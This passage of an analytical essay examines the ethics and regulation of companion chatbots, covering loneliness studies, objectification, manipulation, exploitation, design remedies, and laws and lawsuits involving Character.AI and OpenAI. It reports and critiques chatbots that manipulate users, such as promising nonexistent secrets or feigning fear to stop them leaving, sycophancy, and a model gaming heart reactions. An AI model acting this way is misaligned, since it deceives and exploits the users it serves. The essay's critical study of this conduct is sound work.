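Vince (2024), in *After Objectification*, defines harm as a setback to a welfare interest, such as health, emotional stability, the ability to enjoy friendships, a minimal income or some freedom from interference. Something harms a person if it leaves one of these interests worse off than it would otherwise have been. To show that a companion chatbot harmed a user by making her lonelier, one must therefore estimate how lonely she would have been without it, which depends on what she would have done instead.

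De Freitas reviews studies in which talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness more than solitary activities such as watching YouTube or keeping a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that feeling heard matters more to this effect than how well the chatbot manages the conversation.

A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia was less encouraging. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that 296 first-semester students were randomly assigned to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. But new students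 are surrounded by people who want friends, and someone who is housebound may not be.

Two larger trials compared different ways of using a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which OpenAI and MIT ran. The trial assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by voice or text, with different instructions about what to discuss. These assignments had no significant effects on the outcomes, which included loneliness and dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but their troubles may have led them to use it more. Because everyone used ChatGPT, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

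Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a chatbot's replies invited a relationship with the user. They added a "steering vector", a set of numbers that shifts replies towards a chosen trait, to the internal calculations of an open model. Positive settings produced jokes, claims to have feelings and expressions of interest in the user, while negative settings produced formal, distant replies. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

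| Outcome | Difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| How likeable people found it | +5.4 points out of 100 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations, not significant |

In the first conversation, people also found the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Attachment was strongest at a moderately friendly setting, and the most effusive version put people off.

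Based on questionnaire answers rather than a diagnosis, Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because they liked the chatbot less over time but were sadder to leave it. For about every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, one more fell into this group than among people who had political conversations with a distant model. De Freitas cites a much smaller trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting with a companion or playing word games. Four weeks later, the trial found that the word games had been more habit-forming.

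A product can fail to benefit people without harming them. In Kirk's trial, people who discussed emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. They were no worse off than a separate group who had talked to the chatbot only once; the difference arose because the politics group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may cause people to miss out on a benefit rather than damage them directly.

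Longer studies give more reason to worry, but their participants chose how much to use a chatbot. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Using chatbots socially predicted more loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt disconnected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* quotes the researchers' warning that their analyses were exploratory.

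Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, users who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The links are weak. Chatbot use that was one standard deviation more intense went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and one standard deviation less time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations lower wellbeing. Multiplied together, these give a difference of roughly 0.02 standard deviations in wellbeing. The study measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn first and turned to the chatbot afterwards.

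Zhang and colleagues found that users who confided more in the chatbot also had lower wellbeing, and that less time with people mainly accounted for this link too. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that confiding in other people usually has the opposite effect. Researchers in Finland studied people who posted about Replika on Reddit. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that their posts increasingly discussed relationships but contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups.

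The newest trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break slightly reduced loneliness (a coefficient of −0.10), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16). The fourteen-day group also met more people and spent longer with them. But 84% of participants had mainly used AI for productivity, and some said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

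A chatbot may leave people lonelier even if nobody is attached to it and nobody wants them to be. Such a product would pass the second step of the objectification test. The charge of harm doesn't depend on what the provider intended, and it would be strongest against a companion whose users see less of their friends than people randomly assigned to wait for access to it. Evidence about another product, or about companions in general, is too mixed to support the charge.

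### Whether objectification is what harms

A provider might concede that it objectifies its users and ask what harm that does. Vince argues that objectification is not harmful in itself. She defines it more narrowly than Nussbaum, as treating someone as little more than their body or looks, or emphasizing these. Her argument must therefore be extended somewhat to cover chatbot users, but its structure still applies well enough.

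She compares two men at a party. One discreetly squeezes his girlfriend's bottom, with her consent, to tell her she looks sexy. The other does the same to a stranger. Both men reduce a woman to her body, but only the stranger is worse off, so the harm must come from something other than the reduction. More objectification also doesn't mean more harm. A therapist who attends to her patient's breasts as well as the patient's experiences does more damage than two people having casual sex, even though the two objectify each other more thoroughly than the therapist objectifies her patient.

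Vince finds the harm in three things that often accompany objectification:

- **Violation of consent.** This is what the stranger at the party suffers. Beth, who never learned why the invented companion Mira says it is frightened, has a milder complaint of the same kind.
- **Context-creeping.** Sexual images of women in clothing advertisements, for instance, encourage people to treat women as sexually available in settings that have nothing to do with sex. A rough equivalent would be a homework app that talks like a jealous boyfriend.
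- **Oppression.** The treatment draws on or reinforces the low standing of a group, as a range of submissive girlfriends might.

A verdict of objectification doesn't by itself prove harm, so an assessor who has to show harm, perhaps because a user wants compensation, must do so separately. But Vince hasn't refuted Kant's charge, because she deliberately leaves aside wrongs that are not harms, and objectification is meant to be one of those.

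Her account also makes some harms rather easy to find. She treats freedom from interference as a welfare interest, so she counts all non-consensual objectification as harmful. Mira may therefore harm Beth even if Beth is less lonely. An assessor who relies on this account should say which interest the product harms, because someone who reads only that it "harms users" will suppose that Beth is ill or unhappy.

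### Manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. Persuasion gives someone a reason to weigh, while coercion attaches a penalty to refusing. A manipulator may influence someone in a way their judgement doesn't control, or may mislead their judgement with something false or out of proportion. The definition needs "subverts" as well as "bypasses" because the victim of a guilt trip does reason about what they owe, but gets it wrong because someone has exaggerated it. "Bypasses" also has to mean more than affecting someone's mood, or soft lighting in a restaurant would count as manipulation.

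The clearest example of manipulation by companion chatbots is promising to tell users one more thing when they say goodbye, which works even on people who have only just met the companion. If the chatbot has nothing more to tell, the message is manipulative whether or not the provider uses anyone's attachment. An assessor can often establish this from the conversation, without seeing the company's records.

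Some definitions also require an intention to manipulate, and applying them would again require those records. It is usually safer to call a message manipulative and leave open whether anyone at the company is a manipulator.

A chatbot's general manner can mislead people, just as a single message can. In Kirk's trial, even participants whose model had no access to their earlier conversations rated the relationship-seeking versions 13 points more personalised than the distant ones. They thought the chatbot was adapting to them when it was only being warm. Someone who confides in a companion because it seems to know her may be reasoning well from a false impression, as may someone who trusts it because it claims to have been through a divorce.

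The charge of manipulation also covers manipulation for a person's own good. If a companion invents a worry about its user's health to make him take his tablets, it manipulates him, but it is far from obvious that anyone is treating him as a thing. Objectification is the better charge when a provider deletes a companion overnight, or accepts any loss to one user if the average across users improves, because neither need subvert anyone's reasoning.

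### Exploitation

To exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, usually of a need or a weakness. Both sides can gain from it. Suppose a locksmith who normally charges £90 finds a woman locked out in the snow at midnight and asks for £900. She understands the price, agrees to it and is better off than if she had stayed outside. He has exploited her without harming or deceiving her.

In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) bring this charge against companion apps, arguing that the apps commodify intimacy. Users want relief from loneliness, but the company earns more as they come to depend on the app, so it can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve. Muldoon and Parke call this the engagement–wellbeing paradox. Their title adapts "cruel optimism", the literary theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises happiness but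 stands in its way.

They describe three ways this happens. Constant affirmation makes users want to come back and makes it harder to stop. The company controls the relationship and can change the companion's personality or introduce new charges, while only the user can get hurt. Time with the companion can also replace time with people, along with the practice that friendships require. Muldoon and Parke add that companies make this care more appealing by drawing on stereotypes, such as the docile, endlessly available woman, and by offering race as a feature customers can select.

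Some of Muldoon and Parke's evidence concerns particular company decisions. Luka, which makes Replika, aimed advertisements at lonely men and at people who had experienced childhood trauma. Some users of companion apps have received unsolicited voice messages that they had to pay to unlock, with a line about how intimate it felt to send one. Muldoon and Parke also report an investment firm's estimate that companion apps earn about three cents per hour of use from subscriptions and could earn five times as much with advertising. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night would then bring in about $110 a year instead of $22, which would give the company more reason to keep that person talking.

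However, a company can have an incentive to exploit people without exploiting them. A physiotherapist who charges by the session earns more from patients who recover slowly, but most physiotherapists still try to cure them. Selling care is not enough either, since nurses are paid for care without exploiting their patients. Muldoon and Parke accept that the dynamics they describe do not affect every user, but call them a structural feature of the apps. To judge one product, an assessor still has to find the unfair advantage, such as a price that goes up once a user is too attached to leave.

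When there is such a price, exploitation may be the better charge, because informed consent does not answer it. It is hard to accuse a provider of objectification when its customers knew everything and agreed, as the disputable entries for Carl showed. The charge of exploitation also raises the question of why the customer had no better option. Muldoon and Parke connect the demand for companions to shrinking mental health services and community life. No single provider caused this decline, but any provider can take advantage of it.

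### False friendship

In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) mainly argue that a user cannot be a friend to a chatbot. They also agree that a chatbot doesn't care about its user, which is the easiest reason to deny that it can be a friend.

1. A friend cares about the other's good for the other's own sake.
2. That makes sense only if the other has a good of its own.
3. A tool has no good of its own, because people's purposes define what counts as its being in good condition.
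4. A companion chatbot is a tool.
5. So nobody who understands what it is can be its friend.

Cars and camels illustrate the third step. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But a car is in good condition when it serves the purposes people built it for, while a camel's eating and breathing keep it alive whether or not anyone wants to ride it. A collector may cherish a car he never drives, but he values it for its beauty or history. If he said he polished it for the car's own sake, we would wonder whether he thought it was alive.

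Unlike cars, chatbots talk, and so they portray someone who seems to have a good of their own. Lott and Hasselberger imagine Lamentbot, which plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. When Lamentbot works perfectly, the character it plays is wretched, so the good of the software is different from the good of the character. Neither helps a user who wants a friend, because the first is only a tool's good and the second belongs to a character in a kind of fiction.

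This argument is persuasive about present chatbots, although its fourth step would fail if a system had interests of its own. But it doesn't show that anyone has done wrong. Many of the heavy users Manoli and colleagues interviewed knew they were attached to software, and nobody had tricked them into the attachment. The provider can be accused of wrongdoing only if it encourages the mistake. Luka has advertised Replika as "the AI companion who cares" and called it "an empathetic friend".

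A companion chatbot can be fairly charged with false friendship even if it is cheap and leaves its users happier. A woman who sits up until three to comfort her chatbot has directed her concern at something that could not benefit from it. She may not be any lonelier for that, and the company may have earned nothing from her that night, but she has reason to mind if the company told her that the chatbot needed her. A tool could relieve the feeling of loneliness without being a friend, and researchers can test whether it does, so Lott and Hasselberger seem to go too far when they call the whole idea of a tool for curing loneliness misguided.

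### When the test condemns too much

Any business that sells subscriptions or advertising wants people to come back. If that were objectification, newspapers and gyms would be guilty of it, and the word would be useless for criticising companion chatbots. The defender first answers that using people is not wrong in itself, and that the second step is specifically about attachment. A newspaper whose readers return for the crossword doesn't rely on their being attached to anyone.

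Other respectable businesses rely on attachment. A football club sells season tickets to people who would feel like traitors if they stopped coming. A café owner learns her regulars' names because people who feel known come back. Neither makes using customers in this way conditional on their consent, so on Kleingeld's account both may be using them merely as means.

Providers will stop taking a test seriously if it finds wrongdoing in every friendly café, even if its defenders say that the wrong is tiny. It would be better to treat failing only the consent criterion, as Mira's company does with the contented Amir, as a reason to ask for consent and not a reason to condemn the product. For a serious verdict, the assessor should also find that the provider has violated a duty to its users, or treats them like things in a way that matters in itself, such as by overriding their decision to leave.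 By this standard, the café owner passes, but she would fail if she falsely told a regular who was moving away that the café would close without them.

This reply means that people who disagree about what a business owes its customers will also disagree about objectification, which is the drawback of Fahmy's account.

### When the test misses something

Suppose a charity called Haven gives bereaved people a free companion chatbot. The staff made it warm because they think warmth is comforting, and it reminds users every week that it is a program. The charity has no engagement target. After a year, many users cannot sleep without talking to the chatbot, and they see their friends less often than people randomly assigned to a waiting list do. Kirk's trial makes such a case believable because a warmer manner increased attachment even though the researchers had nothing to sell.

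Haven passes the second step because its plans would make just as much sense if nobody became attached. A critic will say that the test misses what matters most, but a defender can reply that this is a case of harm and that objectification is only one kind of wrong. The test doesn't need to cover harm, just as the concept of theft doesn't need to cover arson. Haven's status as a charity doesn't exempt it, however. If its managers learned that users were dependent and kept them so because nightly conversations impressed donors, they would be using that dependence.

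The defender is right about the concept, but the case shows that passing the objectification test should give little reassurance. Much of the dependence on companion chatbots could arise as it does in Haven's case, and a provider that has passed only this test should not advertise its product as safe.

The other difficult case involves no provider. Tomas runs a model on his own computer, and every Sunday he retrains it on whichever messages kept him up latest that week. After three months he has stopped applying for jobs. Nobody else wanted this or gains from it.

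Kant would not excuse Tomas so quickly, because the Formula of Humanity also covers humanity in one's own person. In the *Groundwork*, he argues that a man who kills himself to escape misery uses himself merely as a means to keeping his condition tolerable until he dies. His objection to drunkenness in the *Metaphysics of Morals*, that it leaves people unable for a time to use their powers, is closer to this case. For the sake of a pleasant evening, Tomas is likewise damaging his capacity to set and pursue ends.

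This conclusion is hard to support with an account based on consent, since Tomas consents to everything he does to himself. On Wednesday, when he wants to sleep, he could delete the model but doesn't, which makes it harder to argue that he set a trap for himself on Sunday.

A deeper problem, which Kant noticed, is that I seem able to release myself from a duty to myself whenever I like, so it doesn't bind me. His answer is that people are both creatures with appetites and free, rational beings, and that they owe the duty to the humanity in themselves. On this view they have no more right to waive it than to sell themselves. Anyone who accepts this can say, with Fahmy, that Tomas is violating a duty that consent cannot cancel, while others will say that he is harming himself and will probably give him the same advice.

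The distinction makes little practical difference to an assessor when there is no company to hold to account. That would change if a company sold Tomas a companion with a slider marked "harder to leave" and earned more from people who turned it up. He would have asked for the attachment, but the company would be using it to make money, and his choice on Sunday would not show that he still consented on Wednesday.

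### Five products and five charges

The table compares Haven and Tomas's model with three more invented products.

- **Rowan** costs $8 a month, and most of its users say they feel better for it. The company chose its personality because bereaved users bonded with it and renewed, but has never told them so. Advertisements call it "a friend who truly cares".
- **Juno** tells users plainly that it is software. After a year its price triples, with a month's notice, because the company has found that long-standing users will pay rather than lose it.
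- **Pip** is a cartoon mascot in a free homework app that carries advertising. When children close the app, Pip promises them a secret that doesn't exist. This works as well on the first day as on the hundredth.

| Product | Objectification | Harm | Manipulation | Exploitation | False friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan | Fits; the company relies on a bond that users cannot knowingly refuse to serve | Unproven; users feel better, but nobody has compared them with anyone else | Fits partly; the company hides why Rowan is so comforting | Fits partly; it takes advantage of grief, though at a low price | Fits; the advertisements say that Rowan cares |
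| Juno | Fits; refusing means losing the companion | Fits users who cannot afford the increase | Fails; the price and the notice are clear | Fits best; the price depends on how hard it is to leave | Fails |
| Pip | Fits partly; it gets around the decision to stop, but does not need attachment | Unanswered; it depends on lost sleep and schoolwork | Fits best; the promise is false | Fits partly; advertising profits from children's weak self-control | Fails; nobody presents Pip as a friend |
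| Haven | Fails, unless the charity comes to rely on users' dependence | Fits best; users see less of their friends than the waiting list does | Fails | Fails; the charity takes no advantage of anyone | Fails; it says that it is a program |
| Tomas's model | Fits only if people have duties to themselves | Fits; he has stopped looking for work | Fits partly; on Sundays he sets out to defeat his weekday judgement | Fails; nobody else gains | Fails; he knows what he built |

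## Turning a verdict into design changes and legal duties

A provider whose product fails the test can usually keep the companion and change what it tells users, what it lets them refuse, how the chatbot responds when they say goodbye, or what training rewards. It doesn't have to make the chatbot cold. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, point out that people see human qualities in conversational software even when nobody designed it to have them, and that a companion needs some of those qualities to be useful. But a provider can make each of these changes formally without correcting the wrong.

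### Telling users what the replies are for

A provider that hides its purpose should disclose what it tunes replies to achieve, what behaviour results and what it earns from that behaviour. Rowan's company could write, "We chose Rowan's personality because bereaved people bonded with it and kept their subscriptions," and show this to users before their first payment. Mira's company would have to explain the frightened line again when it appears, since few people remember a sign-up screen six months later.

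Telling people that the chatbot is software is not enough, because they can know that without knowing why it talks as it does. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed already knew it was software.

A provider might technically comply with the disclosure requirement by saying that it tunes its companion for "quality", when "quality" is its internal name for a prediction of which users will renew. It might also have the companion make the disclosure in character ("they only keep me if you stay, you know"), which turns the disclosure into another plea for the user to stay. An assessor should compare the wording with the actual reward signal, then ask some users after a week how the company gains when they stay.

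The provider can also repeat its live test with the disclosure in place. If Mira's line stops raising renewals once people know why Mira says it, the line depended on hiding its purpose, and the provider should drop it. If the line still works, that result is less reassuring than it may seem, because Carl has read the help page and still renews.

### Making refusal cost little

On Kleingeld's account, the provider's use of people has to depend on their consent. An opt-out buried in a menu fails this condition, because users who never find it have not consented. The behaviour should stay off until the user turns it on, and people who leave it off should get the same companion at the same price.

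Juno's users mainly need a way out. They should be able to cancel as easily as they joined and take the character and its memories to another service, and they should keep paying the old price until they have had time to move. Carl, by contrast, is free to refuse but fails to when Mira pleads. The company could let him cancel in the middle of the month, when she isn't pleading, and then not raise the subject again.

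This remedy is easy to fake. The version of Mira without the frightened line might also forget users' names, so users who decline the line would lose the companion they liked. An update might turn the line back on without telling them. The download might be a thousand pages of old messages that no other app can load. To catch these problems, one tester can decline everything on the first day while another accepts everything, and the two can compare their companions a month later.

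### Letting people say goodbye

If a product overrides users' goodbyes, its provider should require the chatbot to reply only once when a user indicates that they are leaving. The reply should accept the goodbye without asking a question, opening a new topic or claiming to be hurt. The app should not send a notification about the user's departure afterwards.

*Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Binns and colleagues, 2022) lists "directive respect", which means changing one's behaviour to recognise the authority of a stated preference. This describes the rule well. The chatbot need not understand the preference or feel anything about it.

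The rule needs exceptions for reminders that the user asked for and for goodbyes that may mean someone intends to kill themselves. Providers should keep the second exception narrow. Otherwise, a chatbot could treat every "I'm done" as a crisis, and the exception would become an excuse to keep people talking.

A provider with a retention target can pass the farewell audit by moving its hooks away from the goodbye. The chatbot might hint at its secret just before the user says goodbye, or the app might send a morning notification saying that Mira has been thinking about you. Counting farewells won't expose this, since the count can rise for unrelated reasons, as when Meta's assistant learned to say "bye" more often merely because goodbyes attracted heart reactions. An auditor should read the last few messages before each farewell and leave notifications on for a day.

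### Changing what training rewards

Banning a tactic does not remove the reward that produced it, so training may produce another. A provider that rewards retention should therefore change the training objective to include the user's own goals, which the user could state at the start and revise later. These might be rehearsing difficult phone calls, being asleep by eleven, or having company on Sunday evenings. The provider would then ask the user whether the companion helped, preferably a few days later, when the warmth of the conversation has worn off.

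The easiest way to imitate a real design change is to give user welfare a token weight in the reward formula. As the bedtime example showed, the chatbot can then still choose the guilt-inducing reply every time. Another way is to offer users a menu of goals that all require more chatting, such as "grow closer to Mira".

A provider may also go wrong by choosing people's goals for them. Seymour and colleagues observe that guiding a visually impaired person without asking may be considerate but still disrespectful, because it diminishes that person's agency. A companion chatbot that nags a contented user to go out and make friends does something similar.

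The best check is what a company does when the two aims conflict. Suppose version A of a chatbot keeps 62% of users for a month and 40% say it helped with their goal, while version B keeps 58% and 55% say it helped. If the company releases version A, the assessor should ask why. The company may have a good reason once, but if it makes the same choice four times in a row, its real objective is retention, whatever the formula contains.

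This is also the only one of the four remedies that would do much for Haven, whose users became dependent although nobody deceived them or pleaded with them to stay.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. The definition may include general assistants. However, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, it is unclear which repeated exchanges count as "sustained". The table applies the statute to Mira.

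| Section | What the operator must do | What it would change at Mira's company |
|---|---|---|
| 22602(a) | Tell users that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | Probably nothing, because Mira's users know it is software |
| 22602(b) | Maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, including referrals to crisis services | It needs a protocol, but can keep the frightened line |
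| 22602(c) | For users it knows are minors, disclose that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content | Little for Dina, as long as the company can maintain that it doesn't know she is ten |
| 22603 | From July 2027, report crisis referrals and suicide protocols to the state every year | Nothing about renewals or pleas, since the report may include only the listed items |
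| 22604 | Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | One sentence in the app |
| 22605 | Pay people injured by a violation their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Nothing for Beth, because the line violates none of these sections |

So the company could comply with every section and keep frightening people into renewing. The statute would cover a more extreme plea, such as the suicide threat in Chen and Hiniker's study, because it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing such content. It would not cover a milder message that worked just as well.

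An earlier draft of the bill came closer to the test. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, it would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, and to submit to regular third-party audits. The first duty might have covered a companion that keeps producing one more secret, as Pip does. The enacted text contains neither duty. A later analysis for the California Legislature records that self-reporting replaced the audits and that the bill lost some of its support after this and other changes.

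### Other states and the European Union

New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025. Operators must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. They must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (though not more than once a day) and at least every three hours while it continues. Unlike California's three-hour reminder, this one also applies to adults. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law's definition of a companion mentions systems that ask unprompted questions about emotions, so the drafters had noticed how companions draw people in, but the law still allows operators to do this.

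Washington State's House Bill 2225, from the 2026 session, includes in its list of manipulative techniques simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less or delete an account. It also lists presenting a purchase as necessary to maintain the relationship. These provisions are close to the rule proposed above, but they protect only minors, so a company could still use its frightened line on Carl, who is an adult.

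The European Union's AI Act has a disclosure rule and two relevant prohibitions. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

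Mira would probably be lawful because a $12 renewal is hardly significant harm, although Kant's objection does not depend on harm. In another respect the Act is broader than the Kantian test, because both bans cover practices that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective.

Teo and colleagues argue that the Act fits companion chatbots badly because some vulnerabilities emerge during the relationship, while legal categories depend on identifying vulnerable people in advance. A healthy, well-paid 40-year-old man belongs to none of the Act's protected groups when he downloads a companion, but confiding in it every night for a year may make him easy to exploit.

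In April 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, the best-known penalty against a companion company. It found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data, gave them an inadequate privacy notice and did not effectively check their ages. Fixing these three problems would not stop a company from using its customers' attachment to the chatbot.

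Even so, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a rule close to Kleingeld's idea of consent. When a company relies on consent to process personal data, withdrawing that consent must be as easy as giving it. The rule concerns only data, and companies can often rely on another legal basis, such as a contract. But legislators could borrow it almost unchanged if they wanted companies to need users' consent to make use of their attachment.

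### The Garcia case

Courts have dealt with companion chatbots more than regulators have. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that an emotionally manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026). The company responded that it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide "a space that is engaging and safe". It also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output.

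In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Her central holding, quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, was that the app is a product for product liability purposes, so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". According to a report carried by Middle Tennessee State University, she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive that output.

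Both points affect how a court might treat a chatbot's plea to stay. The words "I'm frightened of being alone" look like expression, but the decision to show them to every user on the last day of a subscription looks like design, so a plaintiff would do better to challenge that decision. Users' right to receive a chatbot's words may also protect Amir, who enjoys the clinging. That is a practical reason to ask adults first whether they want such lines rather than ban them outright.

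A product is defective if it is unreasonably dangerous, and a design can be dangerous even if nobody is using another person. Of the claims listed in Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), unjust enrichment is the closest to Kant, because it concerns what the company took from a person, while the others mainly concern what he suffered. It requires a defendant to return a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, but it doesn't require proof that the company intended to benefit from his attachment. Judge Conway dismissed a further claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which Futurism notes is difficult to prove when the person who suffered it has died.

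No court will now decide whether Garcia's allegations were true. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI settled several similar lawsuits earlier in the year. According to Jones, the Garcia case ended in settlement and dismissal in October.

### Selling a companion company

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable bid, and reminded them that they could export their data or delete their accounts.

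*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winner, with a bid of more than $32 million for the brand, apps, models and other assets. Harrison Dupré traces the LLC to the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Disney won a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December.

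Character.ai's proposed sale would give the buyer users' accounts, characters and chat histories. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's opening bid required a court order allowing the chats to be moved without asking users again. Harrison Dupré reports that 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They put the number of American accounts at more than 21 million, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

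Character.AI replies that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". It says the transfer is meant to let people keep their characters without interruption, and that it excludes accounts of users under 18.

This is the closest real case to the ownership charge, and the company's answer is partly fair. Someone who loves a character would probably rather see it sold than see it disappear. The price also covers the brand and the models, so it doesn't show how much the buyer is paying for people's attachment. But a user's wish to keep the character is a reason to ask her about the transfer. The company could move the accounts of those who agree and give everyone else time to export and delete their data. It is harder to decide what to do about people who never answer, because they might hate either default.

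Excluding children's accounts from the sale may not exclude what the company made from them. Jones argues that deleting conversations doesn't remove their traces from models trained on them, and the models are part of the sale. The attorneys general asked the court to exclude both certain sensitive data and the models trained on it. They cited Federal Trade Commission orders requiring the weight-loss company WW and the photo app Everalbum to destroy algorithms built on improperly obtained information. The same reasoning applies to attachment, because deleting old conversations will not stop a chatbot from pleading if its provider has tuned it to do so.

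### Kentucky's complaint

The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in January, names Character.AI and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. (Daniel De Freitas is not the De Freitas who audited goodbyes.) Kentucky alleges that they designed characters to entice children "in a manner that prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing", and that the product exploits children's developmental vulnerabilities. Of the allegations in the complaint's opening pages, these come closest to the claim that the company used its users merely as means.

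The quotations that accompany them suggest recklessness instead. Shazeer, explaining in 2023 why he had left Google to found a startup, said he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". He compared the work to alchemy and said he enjoyed the chance to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Kentucky reads this as wilful disregard of foreseeable harm, and it may be right, but not minding how people use a product doesn't show that he was counting on their attachment.

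Another allegation fits the test better. Jones reports that Kentucky accuses the company of using minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model and concealing this. If this is true, a child who thought she was confiding in a friend was also supplying training data, and, as with Kant's false promise, she could not agree to an end that nobody had told her about. Character.AI does state in its training disclosure that it trains models on users' interactions, so the dispute is partly over whether children, or their parents, could be expected to know.

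Kentucky Lantern's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to bar false, misleading, deceptive or unfair practices. The first three terms concern deception, but state law defines "unfair" as unconscionable, which leaves room to argue exploitation even if the company told no lies.

In October 2025, before Kentucky sued, Character.AI announced that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 from 24 November. Kentucky alleges that children can regain access by entering a false birth date.

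### The suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints, which share counsel. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

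Those claims rest on deception and data law. The states also make an argument that resembles the test's second step. They cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. Proving this would show that OpenAI intentionally used people's attachment. The states may never need to prove it, though, because a court can find that OpenAI misled parents about safety without deciding why ChatGPT was so agreeable.

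OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all predate the teen version the company introduced in August. The states doubt that the current version is any safer. Either way, a break reminder interrupts a conversation but doesn't change what the chatbot's replies are tuned to do.

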